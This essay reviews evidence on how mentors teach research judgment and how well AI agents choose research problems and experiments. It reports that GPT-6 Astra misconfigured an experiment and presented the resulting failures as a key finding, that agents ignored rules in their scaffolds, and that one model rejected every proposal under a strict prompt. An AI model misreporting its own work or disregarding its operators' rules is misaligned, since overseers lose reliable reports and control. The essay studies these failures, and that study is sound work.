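The students' early careers are evidence against simple selection. The two groups got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and for about ten years the future prizewinners' students had weaker records, with 28 citations a year against 37, before they pulled ahead. If future prizewinners had merely attracted the best students, we would expect those students to lead from the start. The students may still have differed in ways that early citations don't measure, such as their willingness to work on slow and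 risky problems. A student who talks to people in several laboratories before choosing can also learn a good deal about a mentor that isn't in the publication record.

Access is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Committees award prizes, and a scientist about to win one probably knows their members. Ma and colleagues tried to limit the effect of a mentor's fame by looking separately at students who had graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize, and found nearly the same raw ratios. That addresses fame that arrives just as a student enters the job market, but a mentor can be well connected long before winning anything, and can nominate a former student decades later.

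The same study found that students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues think such students take away a portable skill, possibly the tacit knowledge of how to select problems and frame questions. They call for research that measures this knowledge directly. Their explanation is plausible, but the share of joint papers would also fall in any long and productive career, so independence may be partly a result of success. *Mentorship, memory, and honor*, a March 2026 article about the neuroscientist Rita Levi-Montalcini, is less careful with the result, presenting it under a heading that describes it as "scientific proof" of mentorship's influence on careers.

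Mentors may also help students gain access to journals. Scientists rarely appear as senior authors in leading multidisciplinary journals unless they have published there before as junior authors, a pattern known as the chaperone effect. The effect is stronger in medicine and biology than in the natural sciences. In high-impact journals, papers by senior authors with this earlier experience also have a higher average impact than papers by newcomers. A student who has published in a journal with a mentor may have learned what its editors and reviewers find convincing, which would be a kind of judgment. But the editors may also recognise the student's name, or the student may have stayed in a field that the journal likes.

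### When the professors disappeared

These studies lack a change in mentor quality that is unrelated to student quality. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses one that began in April 1933, when the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service. Within two years, German universities had lost 18% of their mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin 5 of 13, while many departments lost nobody.

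Waldinger followed all 690 students who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' papers from before the dismissals, averaged over the professors still there, and then compared how students' outcomes changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed elsewhere. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between departments and of national events that affected every student in a given year. The method, called instrumental variables, uses only the changes in quality caused by the dismissals.

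Selection is much less likely to explain this result, because even students who finished in 1938 had on average entered university in 1930, when nobody was choosing a department according to which professors the government would expel. Some could have transferred later, since students often changed university then, and the data omit anyone who never finished. Waldinger also checked that the results held without the Jewish students, whom the regime was persecuting directly.

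Dismissals could also disrupt a department regardless of who left. Variation between departments helps separate this disruption from the effect of faculty quality. Kiel and Königsberg each lost two of their five professors, but average quality rose at Kiel and fell at Königsberg because the professors they lost had very different citation records. The analysis also accounts for the number of students per professor, so the estimated effect of quality doesn't merely reflect crowding.

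An increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%. It raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, from an average of 19%, and added 6.3 lifetime citations to an average of about 11. These effects are for whole departments, so they include whatever students gained from seminars and other professors. But Times Higher Education reports that the students whose careers suffered most had highly cited supervisors, which suggests that the individual mentor mattered too.

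Some of the benefit students lost when their professors were expelled must have been teaching, but a student whose supervisor had fled to America had also lost an advocate in German mathematics. A companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the same expulsions to look at established professors. The quality of their local colleagues didn't affect their productivity, but the quality of their co-authors had a large effect. The study concludes that local surroundings matter more to young researchers because they don't yet belong to a professional network outside their university. This is at least as consistent with professors giving students access to such a network as with professors teaching them.

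### What the evidence can separate

Feldon and colleagues can't exclude selection, but they largely avoid the problem of access, because a supervisor's connections can't do much for the score that a blind rater gives to a student's choice of controls. Waldinger's study largely avoids selection but can't exclude access. Even together, the two studies don't establish that mentors teach judgment, because selection could explain the whole association with postdocs and access could explain the whole effect of the expulsions. A study that assigned students to mentors at random and scored their judgment blind would settle the matter, but Ma and colleagues rule out random assignment because it could harm students' careers.

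Still, mentors seem to do more than select promising students, because the expulsions changed students' careers too much for selection alone to explain. How much of the mentors' contribution is judgment remains uncertain. The career studies can't measure this, since a scientist may train thirty people and win prizes without being especially good at noticing a suspicious result.

If day-to-day colleagues do matter more than the professor, the usual view of how to supervise an AI agent needs some adjustment. Someone who sets an agent a task and reads the finished paper is roughly like a busy principal investigator, whose measured activities did not predict students' progress. The people whose involvement did predict progress were present during the work, talked about the ideas behind it, and were mostly only a few years ahead of the students. So at least some of what a student needs to learn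 may be fairly ordinary knowledge that many people in a laboratory have, rather than the rare gift of a great scientist.

This applies only to the skills Feldon and colleagues scored. Postdocs may be better at teaching controls and alternative explanations, and professors better at teaching problem choice, the skill Zuckerman's laureates valued most.

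## How do mentors choose research problems, and how well do AI agents choose them?

A good research problem is both worth solving and feasible, and Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, plots problems by these two qualities. Alon calls the first interest, meaning how much a project is expected to increase knowledge, and suggests measuring feasibility by the time the project is expected to take. That time depends on a laboratory's skills and equipment, so the same problem can be more feasible for some researchers than for others.

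If one problem is both more interesting and more feasible than another, the researcher can cross out the other. The remaining problems form what optimization theory calls the Pareto front, along which more interesting problems are always less feasible. This process removes a lot of problems. Alon thinks many current projects are easy but not very interesting, and many others are both difficult and uninteresting, partly because some scientists assume that hard problems must be good ones.

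A mentor then has to decide which trade-off between ease and interest suits the student. Alon would start a new graduate student on something easy, because quick results build confidence, and make the student's second problem more interesting. Postdocs have little time, so they need problems that score well on both. A scientist starting a laboratory can take on a grand challenge that will last ten years or more, if it divides into smaller projects for students. FEBS Network's *Thinking as a scientist* limits a starting student to a question they can clearly answer within three or four years. It also describes a mentor who met every hard problem with "so what?", which tests whether the problem is interesting.

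Students and postdocs who join Alon's laboratory must wait three months before committing to a problem, and they spend that time reading, discussing and planning. A project that looks like a few months' work typically takes years, so a few extra weeks of choosing add little to the total. Alon also thinks that what makes a problem interesting is partly personal. A mentor can find out what a student cares about by asking what work they admire and why they decided to become a scientist, then look for a project that fits. Alon bases this advice on experience and offers no data on whether students who follow it do better. Still, the essay is unusual in giving any advice, because scientists mostly expect students to learn problem choice by watching their teachers.

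In a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming argued that people who don't work on important problems are unlikely to do important work, and that most scientists play safe. He counted a problem as important only if the scientist had a "reasonable attack" on it, meaning a plausible way to start. He estimated that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 great problems in mind, so they are ready when a way to attack one appears.

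Both tests treat feasibility as something one person can estimate alone. The sociologist Joan Fujimura (not the Fujimura whose coding agent chose its own research question) argued in 1987 that a problem becomes "do-able" only when work at three levels fits together. The experiment has to be possible, the laboratory needs the people, money and equipment for it, and the wider field has to want the result. Fujimura (1988) later described a "package" in cancer research that combined the oncogene theory of cancer with the recombinant DNA methods for testing it. A laboratory that adopted such a package got both a question and the means of answering it. A mentor who knows that a technician is leaving, or that a funder has lost interest, can see that a problem isn't do-able even though the experiment itself looks feasible.

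Unusual problems carry an extra risk. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans analysed millions of biomedical abstracts in *Tradition and innovation in scientists' research strategies* (2015). Innovative papers were more likely than conservative ones to have a high impact, but the extra reward didn't make up for the risk of never publishing at all. A laboratory head with six projects can risk one of them failing, but a student with a single thesis usually can't, so it makes sense to steer students towards safe projects, as the laboratory head in the ASBMB column does.

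Models have now solved famous open problems in mathematics, but mathematicians had already established that those problems mattered. Tests of how well models choose problems have to let the model judge which problems matter.

### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

In an early blind comparison, experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers, and gave them higher scores overall. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry out ideas from that study. They recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and randomly assigned each an idea from their preferred topics. Nineteen of the ideas came from human experts and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote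 a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Neither they nor the 58 reviewers knew whether an idea came from a human expert or the agent.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
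| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. They also ended lower, but with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. The models' lead therefore disappeared, but it is unclear whether the human ideas were better. Reviewers who saw the finished experiments considered more factors and found weaknesses that earlier reviewers had missed.

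Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, and newer models may well have ideas that hold up better. The finding about reviewers is less dated. Scores given before the work mostly correlated only weakly with scores given after it, and for the model's ideas, higher excitement scores beforehand went with somewhat lower ones afterwards. Judging a model by how its proposals read will therefore sometimes be misleading.

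### Ideas that stay close to their sources

A mentor also needs to know how varied the ideas are, since an agent could produce a thousand plausible ones that are nearly the same. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used five kinds of agent to generate 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They gave each agent five related papers at a time and told it to propose something new. Four of the five kinds could also search a large database for more papers. To measure how far apart two ideas were, they used a separate program to turn each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

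The agents' ideas within a research area were more alike than human papers were, with an average distance of 0.554 compared with 0.599. Their ideas were also closer to the five papers they started from (0.322) than later human papers citing at least one of those five were (0.410). A model labelled 90.4% of the agents' ideas as using a method that wasn't in the starting papers, but only 10.5% as having a new research question.

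The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage in some ways. The researchers who wrote the later human papers had read much more than the papers they cited, had their own data, and worked in thousands of laboratories. Tang and Yang also don't report how often human papers ask a question that is absent from five earlier papers, so 10.5% may not be as low as it seems. Their claim that the agents' ideas lie in areas with less impact rests on the citations of similar human papers, which predict a paper's own citations only weakly (a correlation of 0.155).

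Four of the five models were also small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, is the best evidence of how larger models behave. The human papers that its ideas resembled had about as many citations as the human follow-up work, but its ideas stayed even closer to the starting papers than the small models' ideas did. So greater capability may help an agent find a respectable problem without leading it further from its starting papers.

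### Choosing between two proposals

A mentor often only has to pick the best of several projects, rather than think of a new one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests this ability with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model's score is how often it prefers the same proposal as an experienced researcher.

To make the labels, Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship programme at Anthropic, and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own and kept 45. A scaffold around the same model then wrote three new proposals for each question. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each question's proposals, first alone, and then revised their scores after discussing disagreements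 in pairs.

At first, when two researchers both expressed a preference, they agreed only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. So the benchmark includes a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference is the label. Baig and colleagues also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40.

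Other researchers agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The figure is an estimate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. For those pairs, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from someone who hadn't discussed it with the labeller, and checked which was higher. Removing different pairs when applying the ten-pair limit would have given a figure between 70% and 82%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

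The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, and the best was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around each score is about ten points either way, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be between 50% and 70%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, at least one would have reached 60% about half the time. There are some signs that Fable 5 did better than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, though both results come from the same 92 pairs.

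The researchers' 17-point lead is easier to trust than the ranking of the models, but it depends heavily on four proposals that each appear in ten pairs. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, human agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. Two of the ten researchers also supplied most of the 92 labels (38 and 27), and four supplied none.

Some of the models' errors seem to come from a habit of following the prompt too closely. Fable 5 agreed with the label 69% of the time when the two proposals answered different questions, but only 31% of the time when they answered the same question. The models were told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but their explanations often relied on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, Fable 5's agreement on the same-question pairs rose to 47%. There are only 18 such pairs,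 but five models improved by 17 points on average.

Another error is closer to what people mean by poor taste. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' preferences closely followed their own importance ratings, which correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models' novelty ratings matched the researchers' preferences better (0.36 to 0.51), but the models hardly considered novelty when choosing, even though doing so would have improved their choices.

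In a less formal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in the real selection for the fellowship programme without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written either. People had picked these two from 40, though, so the better result shows what a model can do when a human chooses among its ideas.

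### Saying yes too often

An agent that generates many ideas has to reject most of them. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reject a proposal because its experiments couldn't test its hypothesis, as when they compare the new method with the wrong baseline. The benchmark contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed, without the results, from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers' soundness scores for each paper determined whether its proposal counted as sound or unsound.

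Twelve models approved an average of 74% of the proposals that reviewers had judged unsound. Unlike the models, the reviewers had seen the results, so some of these proposals might have looked fine at the proposal stage. To check, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The models still approved 65% of those the researchers considered unsound.

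Telling the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong cut their approval rate for unsound proposals to about 20%, but they then approved only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model under the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal under the strict one. If an agent drafted 100 proposals, 20 of them sound, then at the average rates the ordinary prompt would let through about 18 sound proposals and 59 unsound ones, and the strict prompt about 7 sound and 16 unsound. The strict prompt would prevent many wasted experiments, but most of the approved proposals would be unsound under either prompt.

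The models did notice obvious flaws in method. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and gave them experiments that plainly didn't match the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It missed subtler flaws, which are the ones a student most needs a mentor to catch. However, the study doesn't establish how well people would do, because only one researcher judged each of the 327 proposals.

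### Choosing among its own experiments

An agent doing real research would have to choose among its own ideas and deal with the consequences. Most tests that run experiments, including TasteVal, give the agent a problem. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) let the agents choose. Six models each received seven NLP papers that had appeared within about the previous ten weeks, too recently for much follow-up work to exist. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. Each experiment was meant to test whether a research direction deserved a larger study.

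Before any experiment ran, the agents specified a statistic and a threshold for each one, stated the probability that the result would pass, and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Two models, which either hadn't written the proposals or were separate copies of models that had, then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and completed 412. Three auditor models judged whether each experiment was sound and how valuable it was, and two models searched the literature to see whether it was new.

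Of the 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new, which is a good return at about three to five dollars per experiment, including running it. Most of these were steps that many researchers would have thought of, and only 73 were not obvious and went beyond the source paper. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed about two thirds of the experiments of that kind. Of the completed experiments, 66% built on the source paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. On one paper, the four larger models all wrote the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as a team. These models are much stronger than most of those Tang and Yang used, but they too stayed close to what they had read.

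The agents' rankings were less impressive than their ideas. In 38% of cases, an agent's top-ranked experiment was the one that the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment that the agent had written down first did about as well. The top-ranked experiment did better by three percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 15. The two were the same experiment in 47% of cases, so the agents seem to have ranked experiments largely in the order they wrote them down.

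That order favours obvious experiments. In 61% of cases, the experiment written first was also on a list of follow-ups that models had produced from the paper alone, compared with 35% for the fifth. First choices were also more likely than last choices to pass their own thresholds (47% against 29%). The auditors had seen the results and preferred experiments that passed, so part of the 38% may reflect a shared preference for safe experiments. On the stricter measure of whether an experiment was sound, valuable and new, first choices did no better than random picks.

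Kanke scored the agents' probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the result passes and 0.64 if it fails, so lower scores are better. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, while forecasting the average pass rate from the other papers every time would have scored 0.240, so the agents could partly predict how their experiments would turn out.

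The agent that designed the five experiments apparently knew no more about how they would turn out than a well-informed outsider. It had searched the literature and read the code, but a fresh copy of the same model forecast the results about as accurately after reading only the source paper and the descriptions of the experiments. The average forecast of all six models scored slightly better than the agent's, at 0.179. A human researcher who has spent weeks on a problem would expect to have a better feel for it than a newcomer. The study's design may hide some of the agent's advantage, because the descriptions had to be complete enough for another model to run the experiments, so they included much of what the agent knew.

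No people took part, which limits all these results. Models decided what counted as sound, valuable, new and obvious, and two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested. An agent's ranking agreed more with those of models from the same company than with those of other companies' models, so "valuable" partly means appealing to similar models. Without a human score to compare with 38%, we can't tell whether a doctoral student ranking five of their own experiments would do better or worse. The agents also knew that every experiment would run regardless of how they ranked it.

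### Planning real projects

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on work that the research organisation Epoch AI does regularly, including planning research projects. Graders judged the outputs by criteria that would apply to human employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. That average also covers work such as graphic design, so it isn't a score for planning alone. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

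In research, the models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. This is roughly what Hamming meant by an important problem without a reasonable attack, and it fits Si's study, where the models' ideas lost their lead. A good direction can also fail if the agent sets up the first test badly. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the output of the models it was evaluating so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities.

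The companies that build these agents still seem to leave the choice of research problems to people. Kanke cites a risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas.

### Does agreement with experts measure judgment or convention?

TASTE rewards a model for preferring what experts prefer, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. This is a practical concern because Foster and colleagues found that the unusual choices experts tend to avoid are also the most likely to have a high impact. Two experts also initially agree only 53% of the time, which raises the question of what the labels measure.

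Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% someone had misread the proposal, in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. So about a third of the disagreements came from mistakes or bad writing rather than differences in taste. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts that an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. Only 21% came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, where Alon would expect scientists to differ.

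Discussion also seems to have helped. Strongly confident researchers agreed with people outside their discussion pair 59% of the time before talking and 68% afterwards, while averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement. The samples are small enough that the increase could be chance. If it is real, the researchers were moving towards a standard they shared with the outsiders, who hadn't heard the conversation.

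The ten researchers' shared standard may just reflect what is fashionable among them. They all came from one research centre and one fellowship programme, both devoted to AI safety, and people who read the same papers and go to the same talks tend to like the same proposals. They also judged proposals that nobody had carried out, and such judgments proved unreliable in Si's study.

The objection is stronger for judgments of interest than of feasibility. Taste has no bearing on whether two people can finish a project in four months, and little on whether an experiment can test its hypothesis. The models' tendency to approve unsound designs is therefore harder to explain as independent thinking than their low scores on TASTE. Hiding the question also improved their agreement with researchers, which suggests that at least some of their unconventional choices were errors.

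Judging proposals by their results would avoid some of the problem, but it takes longer and doesn't remove opinion. Si and colleagues still needed reviewers to score the finished projects, and Kanke's auditors favoured experiments that came out as predicted. The most informative test might be to take pairs on which a strong model and the researchers disagree, carry out both proposals, and have people judge the results without knowing who preferred which. Until someone does that, a low score on TASTE doesn't prove that a model has bad judgment, but it gives a supervisor no reason to trust the model's choice over their own. A high score would show that the model could replace some of a competent colleague's feedback, but not that it had the rarer ability to see that a whole field is working on the wrong problem.

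If people keep choosing the problems while agents do the rest, people may get worse at choosing. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) reports mathematician Terence Tao's warning about a "flattening of the difficulty profile" of a field. When anyone can hand a question to an AI system, researchers lose their feel for which questions are hard and which are worth the effort, and the few far-reaching ones become harder to find. Nobody has measured this effect yet. But placing a problem on Alon's feasibility axis requires knowing how long the work takes, and scientists have mostly learned that by doing the work themselves.

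## Can AI agents design the next experiment and abandon a failing approach?

After choosing a problem, a researcher has to keep deciding which experiment to run next and, occasionally, whether to continue. The best AI models now choose experiments as well as human experts or better, at least when the problem comes with a reliable score. They do much worse when they have to judge for themselves whether they are making progress.

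### Measuring the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from running them. The model under test plays a Researcher, which describes experiments in words to a second agent, the Coder. The Coder writes and runs the code, then reports back. It is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gains nothing by being a good programmer. The Coder is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Each Researcher gets 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a processor for training AI models, and must finish within 120 hours of real time.

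Jaffe and Sherburn keep the benchmark's eight tasks secret but published a similar one that they didn't use. The Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (fragments of words) of training text from about five billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is how badly that model predicts good text in the nine languages, weighted equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and 12 million of Zulu. In a sample exchange, the Researcher starts with an equal, unfiltered share of each language, which means repeating all the Zulu text between four and five times. That selection is unlikely to win, but it gives the Researcher a baseline for measuring how much later choices, such as removing spam, help.

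The benchmark measures skill by the computing time it saves. The compute multiplier is the time the human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score:

M = T(expert) / T(model)

If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier M is 40/20 = 2, and a laboratory using the model could get the same result on the same hardware in half the time. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the worse of the two final scores. If the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, M is 10/40 = 0.25. The worse run counts as having used all 40 hours, even if it stopped improving after 15. A narrow win can therefore look like a large saving, because a model that passes the expert's final score at hour 20 gets an M of 2 even if the expert reached that score at hour 15.

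The human participants were 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task. They had the same Coder and budgets as the models, but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt on each task became the baseline. This is a demanding standard because a model's average over six runs is compared with the best of about three people.

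Of 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The confidence interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0).

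The quality of the final results has not improved at this faster pace. Models' performance with the full 40 hours has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period. The newest models do reach a given result much sooner than their predecessors, which is valuable to a laboratory that is short of computing time but less helpful to one that is stuck.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put the faster trend into a forecasting model of AI progress. The share of simulations in which improvements in research taste alone make AI research accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that models get better at choosing problems as fast as at choosing experiments, which the weak results on TASTE and RTASTE give little reason to believe.

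### What the experts still did better

The models' successful submissions were mostly combinations of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of them, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. About 72% of them combined existing components, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% changed a component substantially. Because the tasks didn't require invention, they can't show whether people are better at it than models.

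People and models differed more clearly in how they treated small improvements. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between runs of the same setup, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that sets the chance elements of a training run), so it had little basis for telling a better method from a lucky run.

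Fable 5.1 also seldom gave up on an idea while an experiment was under way. It packed several training runs into one experiment, where people typically changed one thing at a time, and it usually cancelled an experiment only because of a software fault. Its multiplier was still 1.68, but the interval of 0.76 to 3.81 is too wide to show whether it was ahead of the experts. On tasks like these, persisting with a bad idea wastes only some hours of computing time.

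At least one model could set its own rules for stopping an experiment when its scaffold made it think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn changed the scaffold for Claude Opus 5.0 so that it had to keep reasoning between experiments, up to a set amount, instead of waiting idly. The model then often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the results that would make it stop an experiment. Its estimated efficiency was 1.38 times what it had been, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

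Good predictions would help a Researcher avoid pointless experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments and the earlier results from the same run, and had them predict each experiment's score. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from always guessing the previous score and the minimum that random variation allows. Like the forecasts in Kanke's study, these predictions are much better than guesswork but not good enough to replace the experiments.

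### Choosing a better next step than a researcher did

Anthropic tested a similar decision using its own researchers' work. It collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude had investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it picked a moment when the researcher chose a direction that led the work astray before it got back on track. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

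Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments when a human researcher had chosen badly, and compared the researcher's choice with a model's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, made the better choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and machine judgment, because the selection favors the models.

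The result depends heavily on which moments are selected. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a model wins 64% of the detours and 20% of all other decisions. It would win half overall only if detours made up more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions. This is a rough guide, because many real decisions are probably neither detours nor especially strong moves, but it suggests that replacing the researcher would have made most sessions worse.

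Another weakness of the judging is that nobody tried the models' suggestions. The judge knew how the researcher's direction had turned out but had to guess how the model's alternative would have turned out, and Si's study found that ideas from models can seem less promising once someone carries them out. The improvement from 51% to 64%, about 17 more wins, is more informative than either figure because both models were tested on the same moments. Such a model could plausibly serve as a second opinion for a researcher who already suspects that a session has gone wrong.

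### Six days on an open question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a whole project and no score to improve. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and researchers who wrote it review the agent's result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question. The two questions were how to control the personality a language model adopts and how to detect when a model for tabular data starts receiving a different kind of data.

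For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and a separate budget for experiments. The reviewers gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the tables paper 1 ("Strong Reject"). They complained about poorly justified data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow, and dense writing.

Both reviewers said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches, and both were impressed by the agents' literature reviews. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help. But they began to struggle when they had to interpret the early results.

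The agent working on personality had set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. It tried one, got some basic positive results, and settled on it after five hours without testing the others. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

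Both agents relied on small datasets that were artificial or that they had picked by hand. A small test that detects a real effect only three times in ten will make a good idea look like a failure seven times in ten. The agents also started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so the hasty tests eliminated the most interesting ones first. Checkhov would have kept adjusting the thread for days before concluding anything about the sapphire. The agents had the time and money to keep adjusting their experiments too, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

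Later they made the opposite mistake and stuck with a project that was clearly going badly. Each agent could use an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and several outside reviewing tools. In 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, including that the personality traits were hand-picked. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less, until the papers were honest but contained little of interest. They could have started again with fresh copies of the model that knew nothing of the failed approach, but they rarely did.

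The AI reviews may have been less useful than they look in hindsight. They mixed the most serious objections with many minor ones, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the agents' reviewer could recognise a good paper or would reject every paper, as GPT-5.4 did under the strict prompt in Ho's study. A human mentor's advice to start again carries more weight partly because the student has heard the same mentor say that other projects were worth saving.

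The agents could abandon a claim when the evidence went against it. The personality agent tested a rival method with an equal training budget and dropped its main claim when the result overturned it. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in either run that the agent had misrepresented its results to make the paper look better. But neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours or so.

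To check whether the model or its scaffold was to blame, the team repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent did better in finding a dataset where the change had occurred naturally. But it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another, and began a larger test of a candidate only after most of the money was gone. Like the first agent, which had left most of its budget unspent, it ended with a negative result based on experiments too small to be decisive.

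A better scaffold might still prevent some of this. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Nature news story, reports an outside expert's view that the system had too few guardrails and that tighter constraints would solve part of the problem. A software fault also reset the agent 14 times in the tables run and five times in the personality run, each time erasing some of what it had learned. But the agents ignored several rules already in the scaffold, including one about how long to explore. When the team had Claude Fable 5 redesign the scaffold after some pilot runs, it made much the same mistake it was supposed to fix, basing sweeping changes on a single run.

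The study's design may also have counted against the agents. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, had already answered the questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed the tables agent to write up a negative result. These factors don't make the five-hour exploration look like good judgment, but a blind reviewer might have scored the papers a little higher.

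### Looking for a method that people had already found

InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, relies less on opinion. It measures whether agents can invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they have never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human technique is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, 75 times as much as a Researcher in TasteVal, and no internet access.

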